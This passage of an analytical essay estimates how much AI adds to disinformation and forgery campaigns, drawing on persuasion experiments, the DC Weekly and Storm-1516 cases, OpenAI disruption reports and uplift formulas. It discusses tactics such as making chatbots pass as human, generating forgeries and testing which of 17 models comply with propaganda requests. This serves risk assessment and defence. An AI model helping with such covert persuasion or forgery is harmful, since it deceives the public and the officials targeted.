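Chen and colleagues then added the cost of getting people's attention. They estimated $48 to $74 per persuaded voter for chatbots, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign methods. But a campaign with more money can buy more advertising, while few voters will talk politics with a chatbot. The researchers therefore judged that chatbots did not yet have much more potential for mass persuasion than existing methods.

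The models have improved since. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar survey of 12,988 people, run in August 2025. It tested four models from different companies. The chatbots raised support for the position they argued by about 20 percentage points on average, and short human-made videos raised it by about 14. Part of the gap may come from comparing a conversation with a video.

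In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) removed that difference by having both the AI and the human persuaders use text chats. Participants rated a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the policy again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who researched the issues beforehand and could win £1,000. The AI was more persuasive than the debaters, many of whom later returned for eight hours of coaching against it.

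| Human persuaders | Their shift, in points | AI's lead, in points | AI's shift as a multiple of theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 | 1.4 |

The uplift falls by about half from the top row to the bottom, although the AI's performance barely changes. The top row is appropriate for assessing four amateur activists, and a figure from near the bottom is appropriate for a well-staffed intelligence service.

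AI's advantage came largely from speed. The debaters' replies were 54 words long and took about 95 seconds each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6).

A fake account that answers in 300 words within a second doesn't look like a person. An operator who wants the chatbot to pass for human has to slow it down, and then it persuades about as well as a coached debater. That is still very persuasive, and one operator could run thousands of these conversations at once. So the uplift for a covert persona probably comes more from scale and saved wages than from better arguments.

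These effects can go beyond survey answers. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. But the experiments all recruited people who had agreed to talk, and the AI argued openly for a policy rather than trying to pass off a forged document. Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on forged letters. In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) modelled AI-run campaigns among up to 100,000 simulated users, but they state that their results do not estimate real-world persuasion.

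### DC Weekly

The most useful evidence from a real operation comes from a single website, DC Weekly, which looked like an American news outlet but had invented journalists. In December 2023 the BBC and researchers at Clemson University revealed that it was part of a Russian influence operation. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues had copied its archive before the exposure, and their paper *Generative propaganda* (2025) analyses the 22,889 articles the site published between April and November 2023, about 94 a day.

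Until 20 September the operators copied articles word for word, mainly from the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and replaced the original outlet's name with their own. From that date the researchers could no longer find the articles' sentences elsewhere, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched stories that other outlets had published the same day. One article carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. The operators were now using a model to rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media with a specified slant. They also had it score articles for importance, presumably to help choose which ones to use.

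After the switch to AI, daily output rose to 2.4 times its level in the busier part of the pre-AI period. Output had dropped sharply in the two months before the switch, so comparing with those months would have overstated the increase.

The range of topics also seems to have widened. Wack and colleagues used entropy to measure how evenly each article spread across 28 topics. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, which is about 1.6 times the earlier figure, though they describe it as almost double. This shows that a typical article mixed more topics, but not necessarily that the site covered more of them. The change of sources is more direct evidence. A model could give a Fox News story the desired tone, so the operators no longer needed articles that already had it.

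Articles from October mentioned guns and crime much more than articles from June, even after the researchers allowed for the wars in Ukraine and Israel. The operators may have intended this shift, or it may be a side effect of taking more stories from Fox News.

To test persuasiveness, the researchers randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after it. They showed them to American adults and kept 880 responses. Both sets raised agreement with the articles' main claims. The older articles did slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Respondents found the website about equally credible in both periods.

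The older articles came from The Gateway Pundit, RT and a few other outlets, whose writers were already paid to persuade, so this result is not a comparison between AI and Russian propagandists specifically. AI matched these writers but showed no sign of surpassing them.

It is also unclear why making writing easier would have raised output, since the operators had been doing almost no writing and copying an article takes only a minute or so. The extra articles may have come from automating the whole process, including the choice of stories, or from a decision to spend more. Wack and colleagues had no information on costs, could not rule out simultaneous changes inside the operation, and studied only one site. The figure of 2.4 is therefore a reasonable estimate of how much output rose when this operator adopted AI, but a less reliable estimate of how much AI caused it to rise.

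The case record should list reach and outcome separately. The operation spread more than a dozen invented stories through DC Weekly. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated the best known, which claimed that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. People crafted these stories carefully, while the thousands of AI-rewritten articles mostly made the site look like a working newspaper. Copied articles had done the same before September, though a suspicious reader could have found the originals with a search. Nobody has tested whether the yacht story would have spread as well from a site full of copied articles. If it would have, AI increased output by 140 per cent but added nothing to the outcome.

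The operation continued after it was exposed, and its operators soon had several new sites that posed as outlets in other American cities and used the same methods.

### A before-and-after comparison that fails

Wack and colleagues compared one operator at two points a few months apart. In *Amplification to Synthesis*, Cho and Yoon (2026) attempted a more ambitious comparison of Twitter posts from the 2016 and 2024 American elections. The 2016 posts came from accounts that Twitter had linked to the Internet Research Agency. For 2024 they used a University of Southern California collection of posts about the election, regardless of who wrote them. Each sample covers about seven hours around a presidential debate.

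| Measure | 2016: 1,063 posts by known trolls | 2024: 132,923 posts about the election |
|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 59% | 93% |
| Reposts of someone else's message | 40% | 0.01% |
| Shared words between posts on the same subject (1 = identical) | 0.99 | 0.27 |
| Posts published in the same second as another | 91% | 8% |

Cho and Yoon interpret these figures as a shift from repeating messages to generating new ones, which they call consistent with the use of generative AI. However, the samples themselves can explain nearly all of this shift.

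A share of 0.01 per cent is about 13 reposts among 132,923 posts, on the night of a presidential debate. Ordinary users repost far more than that, so the people who compiled the collection almost certainly left reposts out. That would also explain the drop in shared words, because the identical posts of 2016 were mostly reposts. One large group of similar posts in 2024 was about Taylor Swift's endorsement of Kamala Harris, and thousands of people and news outlets reporting the same event will use different words.

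The fall in simultaneous posts is partly a result of the sampling method. To match the size of the 2016 sample, Cho and Yoon randomly drew 1,063 posts from the 2024 collection, or one in 125. If two accounts posted in the same second, the chance that both posts were sampled was about one in 15,600, so even a tightly coordinated network would have looked uncoordinated.

Cho and Yoon say they have not shown that AI caused the differences, and they warn that different teams compiled the two collections and that users' habits changed over eight years. A more basic problem is that most of the 2024 posts probably came from ordinary people, so the comparison can't show how influence operations changed.

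A sound design needs four groups, with known operators and ordinary users in both years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the share of original posts rose from 60 to 80 per cent among operators and from 50 to 75 per cent among ordinary users. The operators' rise of 20 points would not by itself be a sign of AI, because the ordinary users' share rose by 25. Comparing the 2016 operators with the 2024 public, as Cho and Yoon did, would show a rise of 15 points, which matches the change in neither group.

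### Later campaigns

The London non-profit Reset Tech and the Finnish software company Check First counted 230 pieces of content from the pro-Russian campaign Operation Overload in the year to June 2024, or about 19 a month. In a later eight-month period they counted 587, or about 73 a month, according to Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*. That is 3.8 times the earlier rate. The researchers said AI had helped make most of the new pieces, and attributed the increase to free consumer tools.

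That ratio probably overstates the uplift from AI. The operators used AI to make several versions of the same story, and each version counts as a piece. Like DC Weekly's operators, they may also have had more money or staff by then. The count also doesn't show whether viewership quadrupled along with output.

Storm-1516 is a pro-Russian operation that spreads invented or slanted stories largely through CopyCop, a network of imitation news sites. For *Propaganda Forensics* (2026), Icard, Vuichard and colleagues collected 2,646 of its French articles, published on 84 sites between December 2024 and December 2025, and found text left behind by the AI model on 50 of the sites. One article ended with the model's ten-point checklist of completed tasks, which included condemning President Macron, speaking well of Putin and removing every mention of other media.

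Such leftovers, a mistake DC Weekly had made two years earlier, appeared in 238 articles, or 9 per cent, so the operators can't have been reading their output closely. This fits Musser's suggestion that an operator saves most by not checking. The researchers' tests pointed mainly to Meta's Llama 3 models, with some sign of models from the French company Mistral. Anyone can download Llama 3, so no company could have banned these operators from using it.

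Icard and colleagues also found that the articles quoted other people about a third as often as the mainstream French press did, and were vaguer and more negative. The comparison is with journalism, so it doesn't show what AI changed. An earlier set of Russian propaganda, from 2023, also cited few sources and was full of opinion.

*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) reports that Iranian state actors flooded social media with AI-generated pictures and video exaggerating Iran's military strength during the 2025–2026 conflict between Iran and the United States and Israel. Without a count of the images, their viewers or the people who believed them, this report can only describe the campaign. The case is still useful because AI has made this kind of propaganda much easier to produce. A propagandist without AI could repost footage from another war, but an observant viewer might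 find the original, which does not exist for a generated video.

Some AI images in propaganda campaigns work more like cartoons than forgeries. In Kenya in 2024, accounts trying to discredit protesters posted AI pictures of them waving Russian flags. DFRLab's *The evolving role of AI-generated media in shaping disinformation campaigns* describes these pictures as apparently not meant to look real. AI-made portraits for fake accounts are closer to forgery, and they have been around longer. In 2019, a free website began producing faces of people who don't exist, and deceptive campaigns soon used it widely. The years before 2022 are therefore an imperfect baseline for images.

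In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University published documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy that describe a system for collecting data on individuals, building profiles of them and writing messages to suit each one. The documents show that the company had gathered material on 117 members of the US Congress. They are good evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to sell, but much weaker evidence that the messages were sent or that anyone believed them.

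### What AI companies have seen

AI companies can see what the operators typed, which Cold War analysts could learn only from defectors. Google, Anthropic and Microsoft have published accounts of state-backed misuse of their models. OpenAI's accounts are the most detailed on influence operations and cover two and a half years.

| Operation, and when OpenAI reported it | What its models did | How far it spread |
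|---|---|---|
| Operations in Russia, China, Iran and Israel, May 2024 | Comments in several languages, biographies for fake accounts, pictures, help with code | No significant traction with real people |
| Chinese campaign on American data centres, June 2026 | Social media posts, code to automate logins, work reports | No evidence of meaningful spread beyond its own accounts |
| Russian promotion of a front institute in Israel, August 2026 | Promotional material | Relatively small audiences |
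| Russian operation in Latin America, October 2026 | Mostly reports to a superior, plus some fake leaked documents | Category 5 on a six-point scale |
| Iranian operation with invented journalists, October 2026 | Support for planting articles and posting comments in bulk | Almost 100 articles placed |

The 2024 entry comes from Michigan Public (2024), and the June 2026 finding on spread is OpenAI's own. OpenAI (2025) reports that by October 2025 it had disrupted more than 40 networks of all kinds, including scams and hacking. In most of the influence cases in the table, the campaigns used AI to produce more material but did not find an audience for it, as the pre-AI record would suggest.

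The Russian operation in Latin America is the exception. OpenAI named it "Dark Clark" and described it in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. It mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation, and some of its work seemed aimed at politics in Argentina and Bolivia. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated it the highest of any operation the company had disrupted.

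Russian operators ran a supposed research organisation, the Social Research Center, through an invented woman called Mia Clark. They hired people in Latin America who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. Much of what the centre published was original research by these employees, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. In most cases OpenAI did not see the operators using its models to write campaign material.

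The operation that spread furthest therefore relied mostly on unwitting people, as the KGB's front organisations did. The operators also used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents, and they claimed that in May 2026 they had used an email address posing as a regional education authority. But they used ChatGPT mainly for paperwork. If they would have written their own reports without it, AI's marginal contribution to the result was small.

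OpenAI's account could understate or overstate the operation. The operators may have used other companies' models for the content, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that a Chinese operator used more than one model. The claims of success may also be inflated, since some of them come from the operators' own reports to their superior, and KGB officers exaggerated in the same sort of report. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) also describes the operatives using the chatbot to update their bosses.

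Using a hosted model also helped expose the operators, because their internal reports passed through an American company's servers and the company published what it found. An estimate of uplift should subtract the added risk of exposure, at least for operators who use hosted models.

Refusals are a smaller obstacle. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (Bloomberg Government, February 2026) reported that ChatGPT had declined to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. Other models would probably have complied. Quelle and colleagues asked 17 models to write social media posts supporting harmful claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state outlets. The most resistant model avoided spreading the claim 91 per cent of the time and the least resistant 9.3 per cent. An operator needs only one compliant model, so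 the average across all 17 is a poor guide to what an operator can do.

### The 2026 US midterms

The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 were the first US national elections since AI agents became widely available. Less than three weeks before the vote, *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) cited people familiar with US intelligence who said Russia had been the most aggressive foreign actor online, with China and Iran also active. Officials worried that these governments would use chatbots to plan whole campaigns and choose audiences, as they had elsewhere, but it wasn't clear that they were doing so in the midterms. There was also concern that they could try to influence the answers people get from AI-assisted search, making disinformation look more legitimate.

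Meanwhile, the Trump administration had scaled back work against foreign disinformation in American elections, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?*. Sources also told DiMolfetta (2026) that cooperation between the federal government, the states and industry had weakened (*Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*).

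No public assessment of foreign influence on the vote seems to have appeared by early December. If one finds more interference than in 2022, it will be hard to say how much of the increase came from AI, because operators got better tools in the same years that the government reduced its defences. If it finds less, that may be partly because fewer officials were looking for it.

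## Calculating the uplift from the historical record

Since comparing one election with the next can't isolate what AI added, an assessor has to build the estimate from its parts, using historical cases for the figures on an operation without AI. There are five steps:

1. Fix the baseline. Choose the actor, the earlier technology and the outcome, and write them down with a date.
2. Estimate each stage of the operation without AI: what it costs and how often it succeeds.
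3. Estimate the same stages with AI, changing only those that AI affects.
4. Combine the stages into one figure.
5. Change the assumptions one at a time and see how far the figure moves.

Murray and colleagues use much the same order in their general method for AI risks, and two of their rules suit forgery. They don't split a step into smaller ones when records show how often it succeeds but not why. Placement with an editor is one such step, since the record usually shows whether a newspaper printed a letter but rarely what convinced the editor. They also don't estimate uplift for steps that already succeed more than 85 per cent of the time, such as replay on the sponsor's own radio station, because AI could raise their success rate by at most 18 per cent.

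The historical record provides the data for the second step but helps little with the third, which relies on experiments and expert judgement. For each quantity, Murray and colleagues ask experts for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The experts then discuss their answers and revise them.

### How many more forgeries the same money buys

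Suppose a service spends a fixed budget on forgeries that all cost the same. Let f be the share of that cost that goes on fabrication, and let s be the share of the fabrication cost that AI removes. Each forgery then costs 1 − f·s of what it cost before, so the budget buys more of them:

output ratio = 1 / (1 − f·s)

The table uses an s of 0.7, roughly the saving Musser estimated for short posts, and also shows the effect of fabrication becoming free.

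| Fabrication's share of cost (f) | Output ratio if AI saves 70% of fabrication | Output ratio if fabrication is free |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 1.11 |
| 0.2 | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.54 | 2.00 |
| 0.8 | 2.27 | 5.00 |

When delivery takes four-fifths of the money, even free fabrication buys only a quarter more forgeries.

The formula assumes that delivery costs grow in proportion to output, so placing twenty letters costs twenty times as much as placing one. That seems reasonable for letters to editors, and for Secondary Infektion, whose operators opened a new account for almost every post. It is wrong for a website or a radio station, which costs about the same to run whether it carries ten stories a day or a hundred. If delivery costs don't grow at all, the operator can spend the whole fabrication budget on making more, and output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s), which is 3.3 whatever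 f is.

The fake news site DC Weekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day after it adopted AI. If its budget was constant and s was 0.7, the formula gives an f of about 0.83. This is hard to believe, because the operators had been copying other outlets' articles. It is more plausible if part of the budget was fixed, because 0.83 is then fabrication's share of only the costs that grew with output. If half the budget was fixed, fabrication would have been about 42 per cent of the total. The budget may also have risen, and a single output ratio can't distinguish between these explanations.

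AI may cut delivery costs too. If it removes a share d of them, the output ratio becomes 1/(1 − f·s − (1 − f)·d). With f at 0.2, cutting delivery costs by 17.5 per cent saves as much as cutting fabrication costs by 70 per cent. The evidence on writing costs is much better than the evidence on delivery costs, so an assessor with a month for research should probably spend it on delivery.

### From output to effect

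More forgeries do more harm only if somebody publishes them and readers or officials respond:

uplift = output ratio × ratio of placement rates × ratio of harm per placed item

The placement rate is the share of forgeries that outlets outside the sponsor's control publish as genuine. The baseline rate is 0.5, from the American list for 1982, in which three of the six forgeries sent to the press seem to have been placed. Let f be 0.2 and s be 0.7, and suppose that a placed forgery does as much harm as before.

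If better language raises the placement rate to 0.6, the uplift is 1.16 × 1.2, or about 1.4. If editors grow wary of fakes and the rate falls to 0.4, the uplift is 1.16 × 0.8, or about 0.93, so the service does less harm than it did without AI even though it makes more forgeries. At a placement rate of 0.43, the harm is the same with or without AI.

The service would still use AI at 0.4. Fakes from every source would make editors wary, so a service that went back to human writers would face the same 0.4 and have only 80% of its old effect. Forgers' enthusiasm for AI is therefore not evidence that AI has increased total harm.

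Three out of six is also a very uncertain baseline. If the six were independent attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 88 per cent. A forecast that the rate will rise from 50 to 60 per cent would be hard to check, because telling those two rates apart reliably takes nearly 400 forgeries in each group, and American officials counted 12 in 1983.

The choice of baseline also limits how large an improvement in placement an assessor can find, regardless of the evidence about AI. The 1982 placement rate of 0.5 can at most double. The Endless Mayfly network fooled mainstream outlets with three of its 135 fake articles, so its rate could in principle rise 45-fold. The lower rate is the better starting point for mass-produced web pages, and the 1982 rate suits letters that forgers made one at a time.

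### Which input matters most

This table repeats the calculation for other values of f and of the placement rate with AI. It keeps s at 0.7, the baseline placement rate at 0.5, and the harm per placed item unchanged.

| f | Rate with AI: 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 1.04 | 1.24 | 1.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 1.16 | 1.40 | 1.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 1.23 | 1.54 | 1.85 | 2.15 |
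| 0.8 | 1.36 | 1.82 | 2.27 | 2.73 | 3.18 |

The results range from 0.6 to 3.2, so with plausible inputs, AI could reduce the harm by 40% or more than triple it.

When fabrication is a small share of the cost (f), the proportion saved on it (s) has little effect on the uplift. At an f of 0.2, raising s by a tenth, from 0.70 to 0.77, raises the uplift by less than 2 per cent, whereas raising the placement rate or the harm per placed item by a tenth raises it by a tenth. At an f of 0.8, the same change in s raises the uplift by about 15 per cent. Studying the cost of writing is therefore useful for troll farms but much less so for forged letters.

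Harm per placed item is probably the most important input for forged letters, because nobody has measured how AI changes it. It could fall, since a service presumably uses its best opportunities first, leaving less promising targets for any extra forgeries. It could rise if AI helps get a forgery into a national daily instead of a small weekly. Halving it would lower the uplift from 1.16 to 0.58, and doubling it would raise the uplift to 2.33.

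These comparisons change one number at a time. Musser tested the cost model the same way, holding the other inputs at the middle of their ranges. Most of the uncertainty about when AI starts to pay for itself came from uncertainty about how fast people check a model's output.

An assessor should also vary the structure of the calculation. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which reports on a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue for keeping several models with different assumptions and learning from where they disagree. Here, the output ratio is 1.16 if delivery costs grow with output and 3.3 if they are fixed. With f at 0.2, no plausible change in s makes that much difference. Jackson and colleagues add that models can disagree about total damage and still agree on which countermeasure works best. In both versions of the forgery calculation, a warning that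 cuts the placement rate by a fifth also cuts the harm by a fifth.

### Large cases and small baselines

The formula uses average harm, which rare, very harmful forgeries such as the *Protocols* can dominate. As an invented example, suppose a service makes 100 forgeries a year, each with a 1 per cent chance of doing 1,000 units of harm and a 99 per cent chance of doing 1 unit.

| What AI changes | Expected harm from ordinary forgeries | Expected harm from large cases | Total | Uplift |
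|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99 | 1,000 | 1,099 | – |
| Ordinary forgeries do twice the harm | 198 | 1,000 | 1,198 | 1.09 |
| The chance of a large case rises to 1.5% | 98.5 | 1,500 | 1,598.5 | 1.45 |

An assessor who studied only typical forgeries would be badly wrong about both the second and third rows, reporting an uplift of 2 for the change in the second and no uplift for the change in the third.

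Murray and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their method. Their experts give ranges for the average, so the result probably understates the risk when rare events cause most of the harm. They recommend modelling those events separately. One way is to report the chance that harm will exceed some level. In the invented example, the chance of at least one large case in a year is 63 per cent without AI and 78 per cent if AI raises each forgery's chance of becoming one to 1.5 per cent.

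A ratio also conceals the size of the baseline: the four activists in the port example had a far higher uplift than Varsia's service but added less risk. The risk that AI adds is

marginal risk = baseline risk × (uplift − 1)

By this formula, the service in the second row of the table adds 99 units a year with an uplift of only 1.09.

The uplift ratio is undefined when the baseline is zero. In their report on AI-enabled cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues give the example of amateur hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium-processing plant. Without AI there are no such attackers and no attempts, so the analyst has to estimate the absolute number of attacks with AI, which is harder. The same problem arises when someone with no money or editing skill uses AI to make a convincing video of a minister. In such cases, an assessor should report the estimated harm instead of a ratio. If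 AI brings in new groups of forgers, the total for all actors must also be multiplied by the ratio of the number of actors when AI is available to the number when it isn't.

### Quantitative models of AI-enabled cyber risk

Murray and colleagues published the most developed calculation of this kind in December 2025. They modelled nine types of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each type, they multiplied the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, success rate and damage. They did this for a world without useful AI, for the best AI of October 2025, and for a hypothetical system able to solve every task in two tests of hacking skill.

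The baseline came from incident reports and statistics that were often two or three years old, from before most attackers used AI. An outside expert reviewed each one. With the AI of 2025, the estimated risk was above the baseline for seven of the nine attack types and below it for the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies.

Part of that fall seems to come from the method. Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one type of attack, ransomware against small firms. For the others, the researchers used language models to simulate cybersecurity specialists. The models sometimes predicted that AI tools would hinder attackers. They also tended to give narrow, symmetrical ranges where the baseline ranges were wide and lopsided, which lowered the average even when they predicted little change. An assessor who finds an uplift below 1 should therefore check that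 the same people estimated both sides of the ratio in the same way.

When human and simulated experts estimated the same attack, their probabilities were within 6 per cent of each other on average. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated estimates were up to 70 per cent lower. At the end of the calculation, the human experts' estimate of the increase in risk could be ten times the simulated one or more. Language models' estimates of how many forgeries AI will produce will probably differ from human experts' estimates in a similar way.

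Historical baselines would give the cyber models data that AI has not touched. Murray and colleagues had figures only for detected attacks, and attackers rarely publicise their failures. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) also lists missing baseline data as a problem for estimating uplift. Jackson and colleagues expect the problem to get worse because AI is becoming part of operations in ways that outsiders can't see, so it may soon be very hard to say what an attack without AI looks like. Forgeries from before 2022 will always provide a baseline without AI.

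The historical record also lets us test the method on a technology whose effects are already known. Photo editors and free websites made forging easier long before language models did, and Secondary Infektion alone planted nearly six times as many forgeries a year as Fryxell counted for the Soviet bloc and China. If the two budgets were equal, the cost per forgery must have fallen by about 82 per cent. Cheaper fabrication alone could explain that only if fabrication had made up more than four-fifths of the cost. Otherwise, posting must also have become cheaper, or the later operation must have spent more. An analyst in 2013 who used the number of forgeries to measure harm would have predicted a matching rise in harm, yet almost nobody responded to the posts.

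Murray and colleagues intend their method to cover harmful manipulation as well as hacking. For hacking, they could start from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the steps attackers use, but Jackson and colleagues point out that no equivalent exists for manipulation. A list of the stages of past forgery operations, with a success rate for each, would be a reasonable start. The historical record also shows how editors and governments responded over several years, whereas the cyber models leave out defenders' responses.

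### The Delphi study of 272 experts

An assessor can also ask experts how large the risk is. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. Of the 272 experts recruited, 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 risks. For each risk in their field, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, catastrophic, covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

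When asked for the three risks that worried them most, 22.1 per cent of the experts included "disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale", which ranked third of the 24 risks. Experts gave a 12.8 per cent chance of catastrophe to a different category, "false or misleading information", which is easy to cite by mistake. That category covers falsehoods that AI systems produce inadvertently, so it doesn't include forged letters.

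None of these figures is a marginal risk, because both futures that Saeri and colleagues asked about contain AI. In one, governments and companies carry on as they are, and in the other they take pragmatic measures against AI risks. The difference between the two therefore estimates the effect of the measures. One expert, commenting on a different risk, asked whether the harm was meant to be absolute or relative to a world without AI. The distinction matters a lot for disinformation, because states would spread it even without AI.

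Adding a third future, one without generative AI, would fix this, and the historical record could help experts estimate the risk in it. Suppose an expert counts the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion* as the only twentieth-century forgery that contributed to a catastrophe. One case in a hundred years implies a chance of about 5 per cent in any five-year period. If the expert puts the chance with AI at 12 per cent, the marginal risk is 7 percentage points. With only one case, the true five-year figure could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 24 per cent. Separate estimates would still show whether two experts who disagree about the total risk disagree about AI or about history.

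A historical anchor could also reduce exaggeration. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than good general forecasters do, and that people worried about AI may be more likely to answer a survey about its risks.

### Common errors

Five errors are especially likely in an estimate built from historical cases, and each leaves a sign that a reviewer can look for.

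- Using the wrong earlier technology. The sign is that AI gets credit for work that a photo editor or a search engine had already removed. Suppose that a forged letter took 20 days of work in 1980, ten of them on fabrication, and 12 days in 2021, two of them on fabrication. With AI it takes 11 days, one of them on fabrication. AI multiplies output by 1.8 compared with 1980 and by only 1.09 compared with 2021.
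- Counting output as effect. The sign is that the uplift is a ratio of articles, posts or accounts. An assessor who stops there has silently set the other two ratios in the formula to 1. The 3.8-fold rise in Operation Overload's content is a figure of this kind.
- Ignoring undetected cases. The sign is that every count comes from a list of exposed forgeries, with no estimate of the missed ones. If AI makes forgeries harder to detect, the trend can even point the wrong way. Suppose a service makes 100 forgeries and officials detect half of them. With AI it makes 116, and officials detect 40 per cent. The known total falls from 50 to 46 while the real one rises.
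- Assuming that the stages are independent. The sign is a string of average probabilities multiplied together. Jackson and colleagues call this assumption "rarely justified", and explain why it is so common: a model with five inputs has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten inputs has 45. Suppose that surfacing, replay and effect each succeed 80 per cent of the time in countries already suspicious of the target and 20 per cent of the time elsewhere, and that half of the countries are suspicious. Each stage succeeds half the time on average, so multiplying the averages gives 12.5 per cent for the whole operation. The correct figure is 26 per cent. If AI then adds 10 points to every stage in every country, the averages give an uplift of 1.73 when the real one is 1.45. They also put the added risk at 9 points when it is really 12. Estimating each kind of country separately avoids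 the error.
- Treating old model results as current. The sign is an estimate that doesn't name the AI model or the date. Murray and colleagues warn that uplift studies go out of date quickly because each one tests particular models. They therefore tie their estimates to scores on standard tests, so that an analyst can look up a new model's score and read off the new estimate. How much the age of a result matters depends on f. Raising the saving on fabrication from 70 to 89 per cent, to allow for better and cheaper models, raises the output ratio from 1.16 to only 1.22 when f is 0.2. When f is 0.8, it raises the ratio from 2.27 to 3.47.

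## Which actors and kinds of deception gain most from AI

An uplift figure applies to one actor attempting one kind of deception. A threat model describes who would do what, to whom, by what steps and with what result. An assessor should also record the baseline and the evidence that would change the judgement, because otherwise nobody can tell later whether the threat model was wrong.

### Four actors

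| Actor | Likely target | Step that AI eases most | Baseline without AI | Evidence that would change the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State service with a forgery unit | Foreign editors and ministers | Background research; adapting one forgery for several countries | Cold War services, which placed perhaps half of their press forgeries in 1982 | Service files showing that it often cancelled operations for lack of writers |
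| State without a forgery unit | A neighbouring government or public | Writing in another government's language and style | Help from an ally, or hired staff | A run of good forgeries from states that had never made any |
| Hired contractor | Whichever public the client names | Making text, pictures and video for several clients at once | Paid writers, at roughly 7 to 87 cents a post | Client records showing that effects rose along with output |
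| Small group or individual | Local voters, or one official | Almost all of the fabrication | Very few convincing forgeries | Repeated cases of unknown groups fooling a national newsroom or a ministry |

An established intelligence service probably gains least from AI, since it already has good writers, genuine letters to copy and contacts abroad. It may still account for most of the added risk, as Varsia's service did when compared with the activists.

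The baseline for a state without a forgery unit is easy to set too low, because such a state could often rely on an ally's, as Soviet allies did when the KGB brought them into the AIDS campaign. It could also post in bulk without forging anything, as Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey did on Twitter. AI gives such a state fluent prose, but not a genuine letterhead or a friendly editor in the target country.

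Contractors may gain the most per dollar spent. A firm that already runs accounts and websites can reuse them for the next client. Fabrication then makes up much of the cost of extra work, which is when making it cheaper raises output most. The business is also well funded. Quelle and colleagues cite leaked documents suggesting that Russia's digital influence work costs hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

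Reusing accounts has a drawback, though. For *Generative Propaganda* (not the DC Weekly study of the same name), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around the 2024 elections. One interviewee had hired an operation to post comments on her behalf, then found that the same accounts had earlier supported the party she opposed.

Individuals gain the most from AI relative to their baseline, which was close to zero but not exactly zero, as the Crass tape of 1983 showed. In India, fear of being caught often held people back. Influencers and consultants told Daepp and colleagues that they avoided deceptive AI content because they feared prosecution or losing future work. Indian fact-checkers saw use of the voice-cloning service ElevenLabs drop after it began charging about $1 a month, because payment tied a clone to an identifiable customer. Someone who downloads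 a free model or works from another country has much less reason to fear being caught.

### Six kinds of deception

| Kind of deception | Closest match before AI | How good the match is |
|---|---|---|
| A single forged document | FM 30-31B; the Niger papers | Close |
| Mass posts in many languages | Secondary Infektion; the Internet Research Agency | Close for text, weaker for video |
| Live impersonation by voice or video | Telephone hoaxers | Poor |
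| Private deception of officials in a crisis | The Niger papers; the Air Force letter sent to Belgian ministers | Partial, since nobody had to decide within hours |
| Flooding fact-checkers | None of similar size | None |
| Dismissing genuine evidence as fake | Official denials of real documents | Partial |

Historical cases are a good guide to how much AI helps someone forge a single document. They suggest that it helps an intelligence service modestly and a newcomer more, because wording and layout rarely decided whether a forgery worked.

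Mass posting has changed more. Operators in India still paid people to post, since labour there is cheap, but used ChatGPT to vary the captions so that fact-checkers wouldn't notice a coordinated campaign. Taiwanese fact-checkers saw content farms move from text into video. These farms build online audiences to sell advertising or access to those audiences. Video is harder to check because most video platforms offer no way to search for the source of a clip. Most fact-checking organisations also still publish their findings as text.

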